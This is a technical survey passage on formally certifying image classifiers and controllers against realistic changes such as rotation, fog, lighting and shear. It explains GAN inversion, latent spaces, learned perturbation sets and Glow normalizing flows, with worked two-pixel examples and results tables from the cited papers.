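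Comparing GCert with DeepG, an earlier method for rotations and shifts, needs care because the two methods enclose different sets of images. DeepG computes a lower and an upper limit for every pixel that together enclose all rotated versions of the actual test image. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, these limits are 0.120 apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.075 for GCert. Some of this gain comes from following the segment exactly. But GCert encloses the generator's versions of the rotated digit, so a true rotation could fall outside its narrower limits. Yuan, Wang and Su decided against a pixel-by-pixel comparison with true rotations because different interpolation rules give different pixel values for the same rotation.

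For rain and fog, GCert instead feeds the photograph itself into the network, so it doesn't need to search for a code. The network is a CycleGAN that takes the photograph a and a strength t and returns G(a, t). The certificate covers a itself only if G(a, 0) = a in every pixel, which the training doesn't ensure. On 500 driving scenes, the verifier proved that the steering decision stays the same for 97.5 percent in light rain and 61.7 percent in heavy fog. It used loose bounds, so the decision may also be stable in some of the scenes it couldn't certify.

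### Searching for a code

Computing G⁻¹(x) is called GAN inversion and is a research field of its own. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Inversion*, define it as finding the code z that minimizes a loss L(G(z), x). The loss usually combines a pixel distance with a perceptual distance, which measures how differently a trained image network responds internally to the two pictures. The perceptual distance favors a G(z) that looks like x, but coverage requires G(z) to match x exactly.

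The most direct method is optimization. It starts from some code, generates the picture and computes the loss. With the generator's weights fixed, it then works backwards through the generator to compute how a small change in each latent number would alter the loss. It moves the code a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats these steps until the loss stops falling.

If a photograph is outside the decoder's range, the search can converge but cannot reproduce it exactly. Take the decoder from the two-pixel example, G(z) = (z, 0.4z), which has one latent number, and the photograph x = (1.0, 0.6). The squared pixel distance is (z − 1)² + (0.4z − 0.6)², and its slope is 2.32z − 2.48. Starting from z = 0 and moving against the slope by 0.2 times its value at each step, the search goes to 0.496, 0.762 and 0.904 and settles at 1.069. The slope there is zero, so more steps do not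 reduce the squared distance, which is still 0.034. With a real GAN, the search can also get stuck at a code that does not give the nearest picture. The distance it finds is then only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest generated picture.

Optimization has to start over for every photograph. Alternatively, an encoder trained on many images can process each new photograph in a single pass, which is much faster but usually less accurate. Hybrid methods use an encoder for the first guess and then improve it by optimization.

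*MambaStyle* (Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) trains an encoder entirely on generated pictures. The generator can supply any number of pictures with known codes, but the encoder isn't given real photographs until after training. Lopez and colleagues describe the output when the editing direction is set to zero as "an approximation of the original image".

### Faithful codes and usable codes

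Most of this work uses StyleGAN, a family of GANs known for realistic faces. StyleGAN converts random noise into an intermediate vector w, which it feeds to every layer of the generator. The space of these vectors is called W. According to *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021), earlier work had shown that real photographs cannot be inverted into W without significant artifacts.

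Researchers have therefore enlarged the space they search. In the extended space W+, each layer gets its own vector, so the search can, for example, adjust the layers for fine texture without changing the pose. A further option, often called F, also replaces the feature map inside one of the generator's layers. A feature map is a grid of numbers that keeps the picture's spatial layout, so it can record a particular earring or a lamp in the background.

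The added freedom makes images harder to edit. *Delving StyleGAN Inversion for Image Editing* (2022) ranks F best for reconstruction and worst for editing, while W is easy to edit but reconstructs poorly. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) treats this as an explicit trade-off, in which accepting slightly more distortion improves the edits. This is probably because a search with enough freedom matches the last details of a photograph by leaving the region of codes used to train the generator. Lopez and colleagues call the resulting codes overfitted. For these codes, the direction that normally closes the eyes may have a different effect.

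A certificate needs a code that is both faithful, so that the segment starts at the photograph, and editable, so that the other points on the segment show the person in it closing their eyes. A code from W gives meaningful edits, but they show a somewhat different person. The segment starts very close to the photograph if the code comes from F, but the verifier may then prove something about irrelevant images.

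*High-Fidelity GAN Inversion for Image Attribute Editing* (2021), which GCert's footnote cites for the "straightforward" mapping, describes this same difficulty. In that paper, short codes lose detail, while long codes give nearly perfect reconstructions but poor edits. It adds a branch that carries the lost details into the generator without passing them through the code. This improves the reconstruction, but the picture then depends on more than the code. A verifier would have to include the extra branch, which GCert's formula G(z + t·s) does not contain.

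Pivotal tuning, as Chen and colleagues describe it, first searches for a code and then fine-tunes the generator to the photograph. This is valid for certification if the verifier uses the new weights. In the two-pixel example, a certificate through a decoder with slope 0.6 could cover (1.0, 0.6). In a deep network, fine-tuning makes the error small but not necessarily zero. Each photograph also needs its own generator and its own proof.

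### The runway: a generator small enough to search

The runway study of Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer avoids most of these difficulties by using tiny images. The system being verified steers a Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 meters per second, using a camera on the right wing. A network uses the camera image to estimate the plane's distance p from the center line, in meters, and its heading error θ, in degrees. The steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ.

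According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, the original frames are color images of 200 × 360 pixels, and the controller receives a grayscale version of 8 × 16 pixels, or 128 values. Katz and colleagues trained a conditional GAN, which takes random noise and a description of the desired picture, in this case the pair (p, θ). Two latent numbers account for other variation, mainly whether a center-line dash is in view. They then trained a smaller network to imitate this generator, because verification tools could not handle the original architecture.

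The proof divides the possible states into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could output for any state in the cell and any picture the generator can produce of that state. Katz and colleagues use these angles to compute which cells the aircraft could reach next, then repeat the step. The proof guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the initial heading error is reasonably small. If the initial heading is within 10 degrees of straight, the aircraft also gets close to the center line within 16 seconds and stays there.

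This guarantee doesn't require a latent code for any particular photograph. Katz and colleagues use the photographs afterwards, when they measure the distance from each of the 10,000 training images to the nearest generated picture. They call the share of training images within a given distance the generator's recall. The generator is a small network with only four inputs, so a verification tool can find each distance to a chosen accuracy. A gradient search, as used for StyleGAN, can't guarantee this.

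A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from white to black, though the difference usually spreads over the whole picture. In the worst case for the generator that Katz and colleagues chose, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. A second candidate did much worse because it had learned to draw only the gaps between the dashes, so the measure is good for identifying bad generators. They give the distances only as plots, but Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, later tested the same generator on 1,002 frames and found a root-mean-square error of 0.0407 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about ten gray levels out of 255. Over 128 pixels, this is a distance of about 0.46.

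That figure could be too large or too small. Akinwande and colleagues set the two latent numbers to the middle of their range instead of searching for the best values, so the nearest generated picture may be closer. The generator had also learned indirectly from these frames, so new frames might be further from anything it can generate.

The "true" images also come from a flight simulator, X-Plane 11, not from a camera on an aircraft. The distances therefore measure the gap between the generator and the simulator, and don't include the further gap between the simulator and a real runway.

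Katz and colleagues have some evidence that the first gap does little harm. The controller's estimates of p and θ were about equally noisy on simulator frames and generated ones, and nine simulated taxi runs looked similar with either source. But the controller receives a new image at every step, and its steering affects the next one. The guarantee applies to a run only if the generator can produce every frame in it. Katz and colleagues narrowed the generator's range slightly before the proof by restricting the latent numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, because it often produced artifacts near the limits of −1 and 1. They report that this did not noticeably reduce recall.

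More complicated scenes have much larger errors. Akinwande and colleagues also tested generators for an emergency braking system, which receives 32 × 32 pictures of the road from a driving simulator. For comparison, they trained small networks, which they call world models, to generate each frame directly from the state. Structural similarity, the last column below, measures how well local patterns match and equals 1 for identical pictures.

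| Scene | Generator | Error per pixel | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, grayscale | GAN | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Runway, grayscale | Largest world model | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grayscale | GAN | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grayscale | World model | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, color | GAN | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, color | World model | 0.118 | 0.823 |

An error of 0.186 is about 47 gray levels. Some of it may come from the test itself, because the training data for the braking GANs is unpublished and may show different conditions. Still, the grayscale braking GAN is the one for which verification is now complete. An earlier method left 38 percent of the 10,000 starting cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000 in 1,043 GPU hours, proving 6,536 safe and finding an unsafe run in each of the other 3,464. The weak point for this system is now the GAN's images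 rather than the proof.

The latent set of the world model for color images is also easier to interpret. Its one latent number is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so a proof over the whole range covers a known set of lighting conditions, while a range of GAN noise doesn't correspond to any particular conditions. But the world model doesn't reproduce the frames exactly either, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

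Katz and colleagues suggest that future work could narrow the gap by allowing some pixel noise on top of every generated picture. A frame at a distance of 0.46 from the nearest generated picture would then lie inside the certified set if the verifier could handle noise of at least that size.

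## Learned perturbation sets: allowing for the reconstruction error

Katz and colleagues propose pixel noise, which would repair a certificate after the fact while keeping a generator that has no exact inverse. The two-pixel example is enough to show how far such repairs go. The two repairs below are elementary derivations from the definitions, not results from a paper.

### Two elementary repairs

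The simplest way to allow for the reconstruction error is to certify a ball in pixel space around the reconstruction G(E(x)). If its radius is at least the reconstruction error, the ball contains x, so a proof that the label is constant on the ball also covers x.

In the two-pixel example, the score x2 − 0.5·x1 changes by at most √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118 times the distance moved. The reconstruction error is 0.186, so the score can change by up to 1.118 × 0.186 = 0.208 within the ball. The reconstruction's score is only 0.107 from zero, so the proof fails. It must fail, because the ball contains the photograph, which has a different label from its reconstruction. Using the ball is a safe repair because it never gives x a wrong certificate.

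The problem is that the ball must be large. The face decoders of Hanspal and Lomuscio miss by at least 0.051 per pixel value on a scale from −1 to 1. Over 12,288 values, that is a distance of about 2.8 on the more usual scale from 0 to 1. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 photographs of ten kinds of object. The certified accuracy of its method (the share of test images with a correct and certified label) is 84.5 percent for a distance of 0.25 but only 40.5 percent for a distance of 1.0, and the older methods it lists do worse. Faces are a different task, but most of these methods probably can't certify a ball of radius 2.8.

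*GSmooth* (2022) allows for generator error in a related way. It trains an image-to-image network to approximate a transformation, computes a certificate for the network, and extends it to the original transformation if the approximation error is small enough. This requires a true transformation to compare the network with. A blur can be computed from a formula, but no formula is known for turning the head in a photograph, so the error cannot be measured this way there.

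The other repair is to add back what the decoder lost. The residual x − G(E(x)) is a fixed list of numbers, and adding it to every decoded image gives a new generator:

G′(z) = G(z) + x − G(E(x)).

At z = E(x) the two decoded terms cancel and leave x exactly. In the two-pixel example the residual is (−0.069, 0.172). Over the old latent set, from 0.869 to 1.269, the scores now fall from 0.12 to 0.08, so every image, including x, has a positive score. The repair adds almost no computation, because the verifier can absorb a constant shift into the first layer of the classifier. Mirman and colleagues could have used it for the turning head, with a residual that changes gradually from the photograph's to its mirror image's.

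The shifted segment is exactly the one that the invertible decoder produced for the same photograph, so an exact inverse gains nothing over the residual in this example, because the example is linear. If a real decoder drops an earring, however, the residual contains the earring at fixed pixel positions, and the earring stays there when the head turns. The set still contains the photograph, but its other members may not look like photographs.

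In the extreme case, the decoder returns the same gray picture for every code. The residual is then x minus that picture, so every shifted image equals x, and a single run of the classifier certifies the whole set. Getting x into the set is therefore much easier than filling the rest of the set with pictures that x could really turn into.

### Learning the changes from pairs of pictures

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, work on this harder demand directly. They learn a perturbation set S(x), the set of images that should count as equivalent to x, from pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x, such as the same scene in fog or under different lighting.

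Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, a VAE whose decoder receives the original image as well as a code. It has three parts. During training, an encoder looks at both pictures of a pair and returns a distribution over codes. A second network, the prior network, sees only x and predicts a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for the codes of its altered versions. The decoder g takes a code and x and produces the altered picture. After training the encoder is no longer necessary, and the set is

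S(x) = all images g(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x) with ‖u‖ ≤ ε.

The decoder receives x itself, so the code only has to describe the change. Wong and Kolter say this avoids the usual blurriness of VAEs.

They define two properties that such a set should have for a pair (x, x̃):

- The necessary subset property holds with approximation error at most δ if S(x) contains an image x′ with d(x′, x̃) < δ, where d is a distance such as the mean squared error.
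- The sufficient likelihood property holds at level δ if x̃ has an average probability density of at least δ, where the average is over random codes within the radius and each code gives a normal distribution around its decoded image.

A certificate depends on the necessary subset property, because it guarantees nothing about real altered images outside the perturbation set. Sufficient likelihood matters more for generating extra training data.

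Their first theorem derives the necessary subset property from the training loss. Let D be an upper limit on the average squared distance between x̃ and the pictures decoded from the encoder's noisy codes for x̃. Let r be the radius that contains a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. Then some code within r of the encoder's mean, measured in units of its spread, decodes to a picture whose squared distance from x̃ is at most D/(1 − α). Otherwise the codes within r would by themselves push the average above D. For α = 0.5, for example, the best code is at most twice as bad as the average. The rest of the proof uses the triangle inequality to measure the code's position from the prior network's mean instead, which gives the radius

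ε = B·r + √(K₁ + K₂ + …).

Here Kᵢ limits how much the encoder and the prior network can differ on latent number i, and B is a constant that depends on these limits.

Wong and Kolter add that δ goes to 0 and ε to r as the training loss approaches its theoretical limit, but they warn that real VAEs may not reach that limit. Both parts of the loss can reach their limits only if each x has a single altered version. With zero disagreement, the code carries no information about which x̃ to produce, so the decoder can't reproduce two different ones.

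The theorem bounds the distance to the altered picture x̃ but not the distance to x. It also sets no limit on stray images, which Wong and Kolter illustrate with an error function that is zero except for a spike of height a and width 2/a². As a grows, the average error goes to zero while the largest error grows without limit. Stray images can prevent a certificate, since the classifier must also label them correctly, but they do not make a certificate false.

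### How close the learned sets come

The main test uses 12 corruptions of CIFAR-10 pictures at the highest severity, including fog, snow, several blurs and JPEG compression. The mean squared approximation error on test images is 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to about 18 gray levels out of 255, or a distance of 3.9 over the whole picture. A pixel ball with that radius would again be far larger than those for which Emmanouilidis and colleagues report certificates. The error is an average over the test set, so it can be much larger for a particular picture.

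Wong and Kolter also compared ways of choosing the pairs, a choice that directly affects coverage. In the version they recommend, the decoder always receives the clean picture and learns to produce the corrupted ones. It never has to return the clean picture, so training does nothing to ensure that S(x) contains x. In another version, both clean and corrupted pictures can be targets. With that version, the radius grew from 28 to 34, probably because the generator had more to cover, and the approximation error roughly doubled. Even then, the decoder only learns to approximate the clean picture, as it does the other targets.

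Wong and Kolter certify with randomized smoothing in latent space, the same majority vote over noisy codes that Zhang and colleagues use. They draw 10,000 noisy codes per image and accept a 0.1 percent chance of error. They report results at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain the codes of 25, 50 and 75 percent of the corrupted pictures. At radius 3.9, the model trained with the most noise had a certified accuracy of 39.4 percent, and models trained with less noise had 15.3 percent or zero. At radius 2.7, the reported figure for the model trained with the most noise is 86.7 percent, which may be a misprint because it is identical to that model's accuracy on clean pictures. The model with the next most noise reached 66.1 percent.

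No picture had a certificate at radius 10.2. Wong and Kolter suspect that the certification procedure is the cause, because noise strong enough to certify that radius produces codes near the edge of the learned set. Another of their models, trained against worst-case corruptions, still labeled 55.6 percent of pictures correctly when an attack searched the same radius for errors. This result supports their suspicion, although an attack can miss errors.

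In this latent space, the codes of defocus blur and JPEG compression lie mostly within radius 3.9, while those of fog, frost and snow lie beyond 5. A certificate at radius 3.9 therefore mainly covers mild blurring and compression.

In a second test, Wong and Kolter learned lighting changes from about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. At the radius that contains half of the lighting changes, certified pixel accuracy was 12.4 percent. The task was hard even without certification, since the same model labeled 30.7 percent of pixels correctly under changed lighting.

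These certificates also differ from what a deployed camera system does, because they keep the clean picture x inside the generator and move only the center of the noise. A camera in fog captures only the corrupted picture x̃, so the system has to feed x̃ to the generator, which corrupts it again. The majority votes in these two cases are sure to agree if the generator's changes add up, as two sideways shifts of a picture do, but nothing in the training enforces this. According to *GSmooth*, most visible transformations do not combine so simply.

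### A deterministic proof through sigmoids

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use the same kind of generator but replace sampling with a proof. They place the generator in front of the classifier and verify the combined network. For a picture x with the correct label y, the specification is

f(G(x, μ(x) + σ(x)·z)) = y for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ r.

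The label comes from the dataset, as in the mustache test of Mirman and colleagues.

The technical obstacle is the generator's last layer. Image generators usually end in an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which maps any number v to a value between 0 and 1. Methods that split the network into linear pieces cannot represent this curve exactly. Most verifiers that accept sigmoids bound the curve between straight lines once and cannot tighten those bounds if the proof fails.

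Wu and colleagues instead tighten the enclosure only where it causes trouble. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Enclose every sigmoid between straight lines and try to prove the property for this looser network. If the proof succeeds, the property also holds for the real network.
2. If it fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, with a value for every neuron. Check whether each sigmoid's output really is the sigmoid of its input. If they all match, the counterexample is real and the classifier fails.
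3. Otherwise, pick sigmoids that do not match, add a bound with a bend in it that rules out the false value, and start again.

Suppose a sigmoid's input lies between 0 and 4. Its output runs from 0.5 to 0.982, and the straight line between these two points is a valid lower bound. At input 2, this bound allows an output of 0.75, though the true value is 0.881. If a counterexample uses 0.75, the procedure replaces the line with two lines that meet at (2, 0.881), which still lie below the curve but rule out the counterexample. The first round adds at most 30 such bounds, and the limit doubles in each later round. Most sigmoids never need one, which matters because a generator for CIFAR-10 pictures ends in 3,072 sigmoids.

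For sheared handwritten digits and the smallest pair of networks, the refinement raised the average radius the verifier could prove from 0.139 to 0.157, but it also raised the average time from 8 to 84 seconds. For fog on CIFAR-10, the radius rose from 0.273 to 0.287. The gains in radius were modest but appeared for all ten pairs of networks.

The next table gives the number of pictures, out of the first 100 that the classifier labeled correctly, for which the proof succeeded within 20 minutes.

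| Dataset and change | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
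| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The radii are small. The code has eight numbers, and r is measured in units of the spread that the prior network predicts. Even if r limits each number separately, a random code from the prior distribution falls within r = 0.5 only about once in 2,000 draws, so the proofs cover a small central part of what the generator can produce. The classifiers are also small, with two hidden layers for the digits.

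Wu and colleagues also trained a digit classifier on pictures from a model of the shear. At r = 0.1, the verifier certified 86.6 percent of pictures for this classifier, compared with 62.4 percent for one with ordinary training.

### Does "no change" return the original?

In the generator of Wu and colleagues, setting z = 0 selects the mean of the codes that the prior network predicts for altered pictures. The center of the certified set is therefore a typical altered version of x rather than x itself, even though the generator receives x as an input.

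The training data make this worse for some changes. The shear strength ran from 0.2 to 1.0 and the scale factor from 0.5 to 0.9, so the generator never saw an unsheared or full-sized digit as a target. The sigmoid's output is also never exactly 0 or 1. The background of an MNIST digit is exactly 0, so no code returns the original digit.

The missing original matters little in this experiment because Wu and colleagues selected only pictures that the classifier already labeled correctly. It matters more whether the decoded shears and fogs match real ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. They suggest that people inspect the counterexamples, because a failed proof produces a picture that shows a person whether the fault lies in the classifier or the generator.

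The residual repair works here as well. The generator

G(x, z) − G(x, μ(x)) + x

returns x exactly at the central code. This too is only a derivation, but it has an advantage over the repair for an ordinary autoencoder. If training already uses this formula, the network has the earring available in x and can learn to move it with the head, because a residual left hanging in the air would increase the training error. The center would then be exact. The rest of the set would still be as realistic as the training pairs and the network allow, with no proof of how realistic that is.

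### A bound for the distribution and a bound for one image

Another way to tolerate an imperfect model is to limit the average effect of its errors. Emmanouilidis and colleagues use a large pretrained encoder and no decoder. They fit one normal distribution per class to the codes and assign a new picture to the class whose distribution best fits its code, adjusting for how common each class is. A formula gives how far a code can move before the class changes. Dividing this distance by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it stretches distances near the real picture, gives a radius in pixel space around that picture.

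Real codes do not follow the fitted distributions exactly. Let P be the distribution of real codes, Q the fitted mixture, and κ an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, a standard measure of mismatch that is zero only if the two are equal. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that

certified accuracy under P ≥ certified accuracy under Q − √(κ/2).

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that the probabilities P and Q assign to any set of codes differ by at most √(κ/2). It applies this to the set of codes that receive a certificate. If κ is 0.02, for example, and 80 percent of the codes drawn from Q receive a certificate, then at least 70 percent of real codes do. At κ = 2 the permitted loss is 100 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. As evidence that the codes are close to normal, Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that every class passes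 a statistical test of normality, but passing such a test does not put an upper limit on κ.

This bound concerns a share of all pictures and does not identify which ones lose their certificates. The radius for a particular photograph depends on its code and on the encoder's stretching factor nearby. The formula for the radius follows from the classifier's scores alone, so it would hold even if the codes were far from normally distributed. Its weak point is the stretching factor, which Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate with a sampling method called CLEVER. If the estimate is too low, the radius is too large, and the certificate may be false however small κ is. The 84.5 and 40.5 percent figures for CIFAR-10 depend on these estimates, so they are not strictly proven.

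The same kind of bound cannot make a certificate through a generator with a short code useful for real pictures. The bound would subtract the difference between the distributions of generated and real pictures. If Shannon is right about sensor noise, the set of all the generator's outputs has probability 1 under the generator and 0 under the real data, so the difference is 100 points, the largest possible, even if every generated picture looks perfect.

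## Glow: how an exact inverse is built and where it fails

In a normalizing flow, every image has a code that decodes to it, so the flow can cover a photograph without a residual or a pixel ball. Dinh, Krueger and Bengio built an early flow for images, NICE, in 2014, and Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio developed it into RealNVP in 2016. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) simplified the layers and generated realistic faces of 256 × 256 pixels. Peychev and colleagues later used Glow for certificates around real faces.

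All three models are long chains of simple steps, each with a known inverse. The encoder E applies these steps to turn an image into a code, and the generator G applies their inverses in reverse order.

### Coupling layers

A coupling layer splits its input into two groups of numbers, a and b. It leaves b alone and uses b to decide how to change a. In the additive version, which comes from NICE, it adds an amount t:

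forward: y_a = x_a + t(x_b), y_b = x_b

backward: x_a = y_a − t(y_b), x_b = y_b

The affine version, from RealNVP, also multiplies by a factor s:

forward: y_a = s(x_b)·x_a + t(x_b), y_b = x_b

backward: x_a = (y_a − t(y_b)) / s(y_b), x_b = y_b

In Glow, an inner neural network outputs t and the logarithm of s. It has three convolutional layers, with 512 channels in each hidden layer. Since s is the exponential of an output, it is always positive, so dividing by it is always possible.

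Group b passes through the layer unchanged, so the backward pass can feed the inner network the same input as the forward pass and get the same s and t. Inverting the layer therefore doesn't require inverting the inner network, which may contain rectifiers, discard information or give the same output for many inputs. This makes flows practical, since an ordinary deep network can compute s and t.

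Take the two-pixel image (1.0, 0.6) again, with the first pixel as group b and the second as group a. Suppose the inner network computes

log s = max(0, x_b − 0.5) and t = −0.4·x_b².

Neither formula is invertible, since log s is 0 for every x_b below 0.5, and t is the same for x_b = 1 and x_b = −1. For x_b = 1.0 they give s = exp(0.5) = 1.649 and t = −0.4. The forward pass turns 0.6 into 1.649 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.589, so the code is (1.0, 0.589). The inverse pass computes the same s and t from the unchanged 1.0 and recovers (0.589 + 0.4)/1.649 = 0.6.

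### From one layer to a whole flow

A coupling layer leaves half of the numbers unchanged, so the two halves have to mix between layers. Each position in the image has several channels, at first the three color values. NICE and RealNVP reversed the order of the channels before each coupling layer. Glow replaces this with an invertible 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the c channel values at every position by the same trained c × c matrix W. The inverse multiplies by W⁻¹. Reordering the channels is a special case in which W contains only zeros and ones. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Kingma and Dhariwal found that the trained matrix fitted the data better than a reversed or a fixed random order and added only about 7 percent to the running time.

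Each step of the flow begins with actnorm, a layer that multiplies each channel by a trained number and adds another. Its inverse subtracts the second number and divides by the first. The starting values of these numbers give each channel a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the first batch of images.

Glow arranges its steps in levels, a layout from RealNVP. At the start of each level, the flow turns every block of 2 × 2 positions into one position with four times as many channels. At the end of each level except the last, half of the numbers become final parts of the code and the other half go on to the next level. The Glow for CIFAR-10 has three levels of 32 steps each. Each 32 × 32 color image has 3,072 values, of which 1,536 become part of the code after the first level, 768 after the second and the last 768 after the third. The values from later levels have passed through more layers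 and depend on larger parts of the image.

The density of an image follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_base(z) + sum over the layers of log |det J|,

where z = E(x) and J is the layer's Jacobian, its table of rates of change. The determinant det J is the factor by which the layer enlarges a small volume. In the example, the layer enlarges areas by 1.649. The standard normal distribution has density 0.081 at the code (1.0, 0.589), so the density at the image is 0.081 × 1.649 = 0.134. A small patch of images has the same probability as its patch of codes, and because the patch of codes is larger, the density per unit of area is higher on the image side.

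Computing the determinant of a 3,072 × 3,072 Jacobian matrix J at every layer would take a lot of computation. In a coupling layer, y_b does not depend on x_a, so the matrix is triangular and log |det J| is the sum of the log s values. Training can therefore maximize the exact probability of the training images, whereas VAE training maximizes only a lower bound on it. On CIFAR-10 test images, Glow needs 3.35 bits per pixel value and RealNVP needs 3.49, compared with 8 for uncompressed images.

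If the inner network uses rectifiers, an additive coupling layer bends a straight segment only at certain points, so a verifier like GenProve can still follow it exactly. But an affine coupling layer divides one varying number by another, which turns the segment into a curve. VeriFlow, a later flow designed for verifiers, avoids affine layers.

### What lies around the code of a real image

In *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) used Glow to produce extra training images for a classifier. They encoded a real training image, changed the code slightly, decoded it and trained the classifier to assign the original label to the new image. With an exact inverse, the new images are variations of the real image rather than of a reconstruction.

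The code is moved either randomly or adversarially. The random version adds normal noise with a spread of 0.25 to each latent number and clips it to between −0.25 and 0.25. The adversarial version uses three gradient steps to search within a distance of 1.0 from the code for the neighbor with the highest classification loss.

The decoded neighbors differ from the original image much more than the invisible changes studied in most early robustness work. For CIFAR-10 test images, the average distance was 4.18 for the random version and 4.61 for the adversarial one. The adversarial distance corresponds to about 21 gray levels per pixel value, and the most-changed value moves by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes depend on what is in the picture. In one example, the adversarial search covered the windows of a car, which Yüksel and colleagues think forces a classifier to learn the car's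 shape. They also observed that the flow sometimes reproduced the shifts and mirror images used in training.

These distances also indicate that the generator stretches some latent directions at least ten times as much as others. By the formula for the random noise, a typical random move has a length of about 10 in latent space, yet it changes the image by only 4.18. A move of at most 1.0 in a direction chosen by the search changes it by 4.61. A round ball of codes therefore becomes a very elongated set of images, and its radius alone is a poor measure of how different those images are.

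The next table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. "Standard" includes the usual shifts and mirror images, and mixup trains on blends of two pictures.

| Training method | 5 percent of the training images | All training images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.1 | 95.2 |
| VAE-GAN neighbors | 58.9 | 94.2 |
| Mixup | 73.4 | 95.9 |
| Flow, random neighbors | 70.1 | 96.3 |
| Flow, adversarial neighbors | 80.4 | 96.6 |

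The VAE-GAN is a hybrid generator without an exact inverse, and training on its neighbors made the classifier worse. Yüksel and colleagues suspect that the inexact reconstruction is the cause. They may be right, but the VAE-GAN also had only 25 latent numbers, ran with settings meant for face images and, unlike the flow, was trained without shifted and mirrored pictures. When they removed these pictures for every method and used 5 percent of the data, the classifier scored 49.4 percent with VAE-GAN neighbors, 49.8 with standard training and 58.2 with adversarial flow neighbors. The other differences remain, and they leave separating the effect of exact coding from that of a better model to future work.

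Adversarial neighbors from a flow helped even when the flow had been trained on a different dataset. Standard training on 5 percent of SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, reached 81.2 percent accuracy. Adding neighbors from a flow trained on SVHN raised this to 86.9 percent, and neighbors from a flow trained on CIFAR-10 raised it to 90.5 percent.

These results are empirical and certify nothing, but they do put an upper limit on what a verifier could certify. The search reduced the test accuracy of the classifier trained on adversarial neighbors to 76.4 percent, so no verifier could certify the correct label within a latent distance of 1.0 for more than that share of the test images. For the standard classifier, the limit is 58.8 percent. A stronger search might lower both limits.

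### How rounding errors grow

The inverse formulas are exact for real numbers, but computers usually store numbers in a 32-bit format that keeps only about seven significant digits. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* that the resulting rounding errors can be enough to make the inverse fail.

The simplest example is a coupling layer that multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789, applied repeatedly. Starting from 1, the first three results are 0.2235, 0.1458 and 0.1380, and they approach 0.1372 whatever the starting value. After eight layers, the results for starting values of 1 and 0 differ by 0.00000001. Neighboring 32-bit numbers in this range are about 0.000000015 apart, so both results may be stored as the same number. To recover the starting value, the inverse must multiply the difference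 by 100 million, and it multiplies every rounding error by the same factor.

In general, let δ be the rounding error in the code, δ′ the rounding error of the backward pass and L the steepest slope of the inverse. Then

reconstruction error ≤ L·δ + δ′.

The slope of an additive layer and its inverse never exceeds 1 plus the steepest slope of t. Behrmann and colleagues prove that an affine layer has no such limit unless its inputs stay within a fixed range. One reason is that changing x_b changes s, which changes y_a in proportion to x_a, and x_a can be arbitrarily large. The inverse also becomes steep wherever s is close to 0.

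Training gives some protection against layers that shrink their input too much, because the change-of-variables formula contains the logarithm of the scale s, which falls steeply as s approaches 0. However, this penalty applies only at the training images.

Behrmann and colleagues tested a published Glow trained on CIFAR-10 by encoding and decoding other kinds of images, 10,000 from each dataset. They compared it with a Residual Flow, which uses layers of the form y = x + g(x), where g is a network whose slope stays below 1. The table shows how often Glow returned infinite values, and the average distance between image and reconstruction for the remaining images.

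| Images | Glow: infinite values | Glow: error otherwise | Residual Flow: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Uniform random noise | 100% | – | 0.017 |

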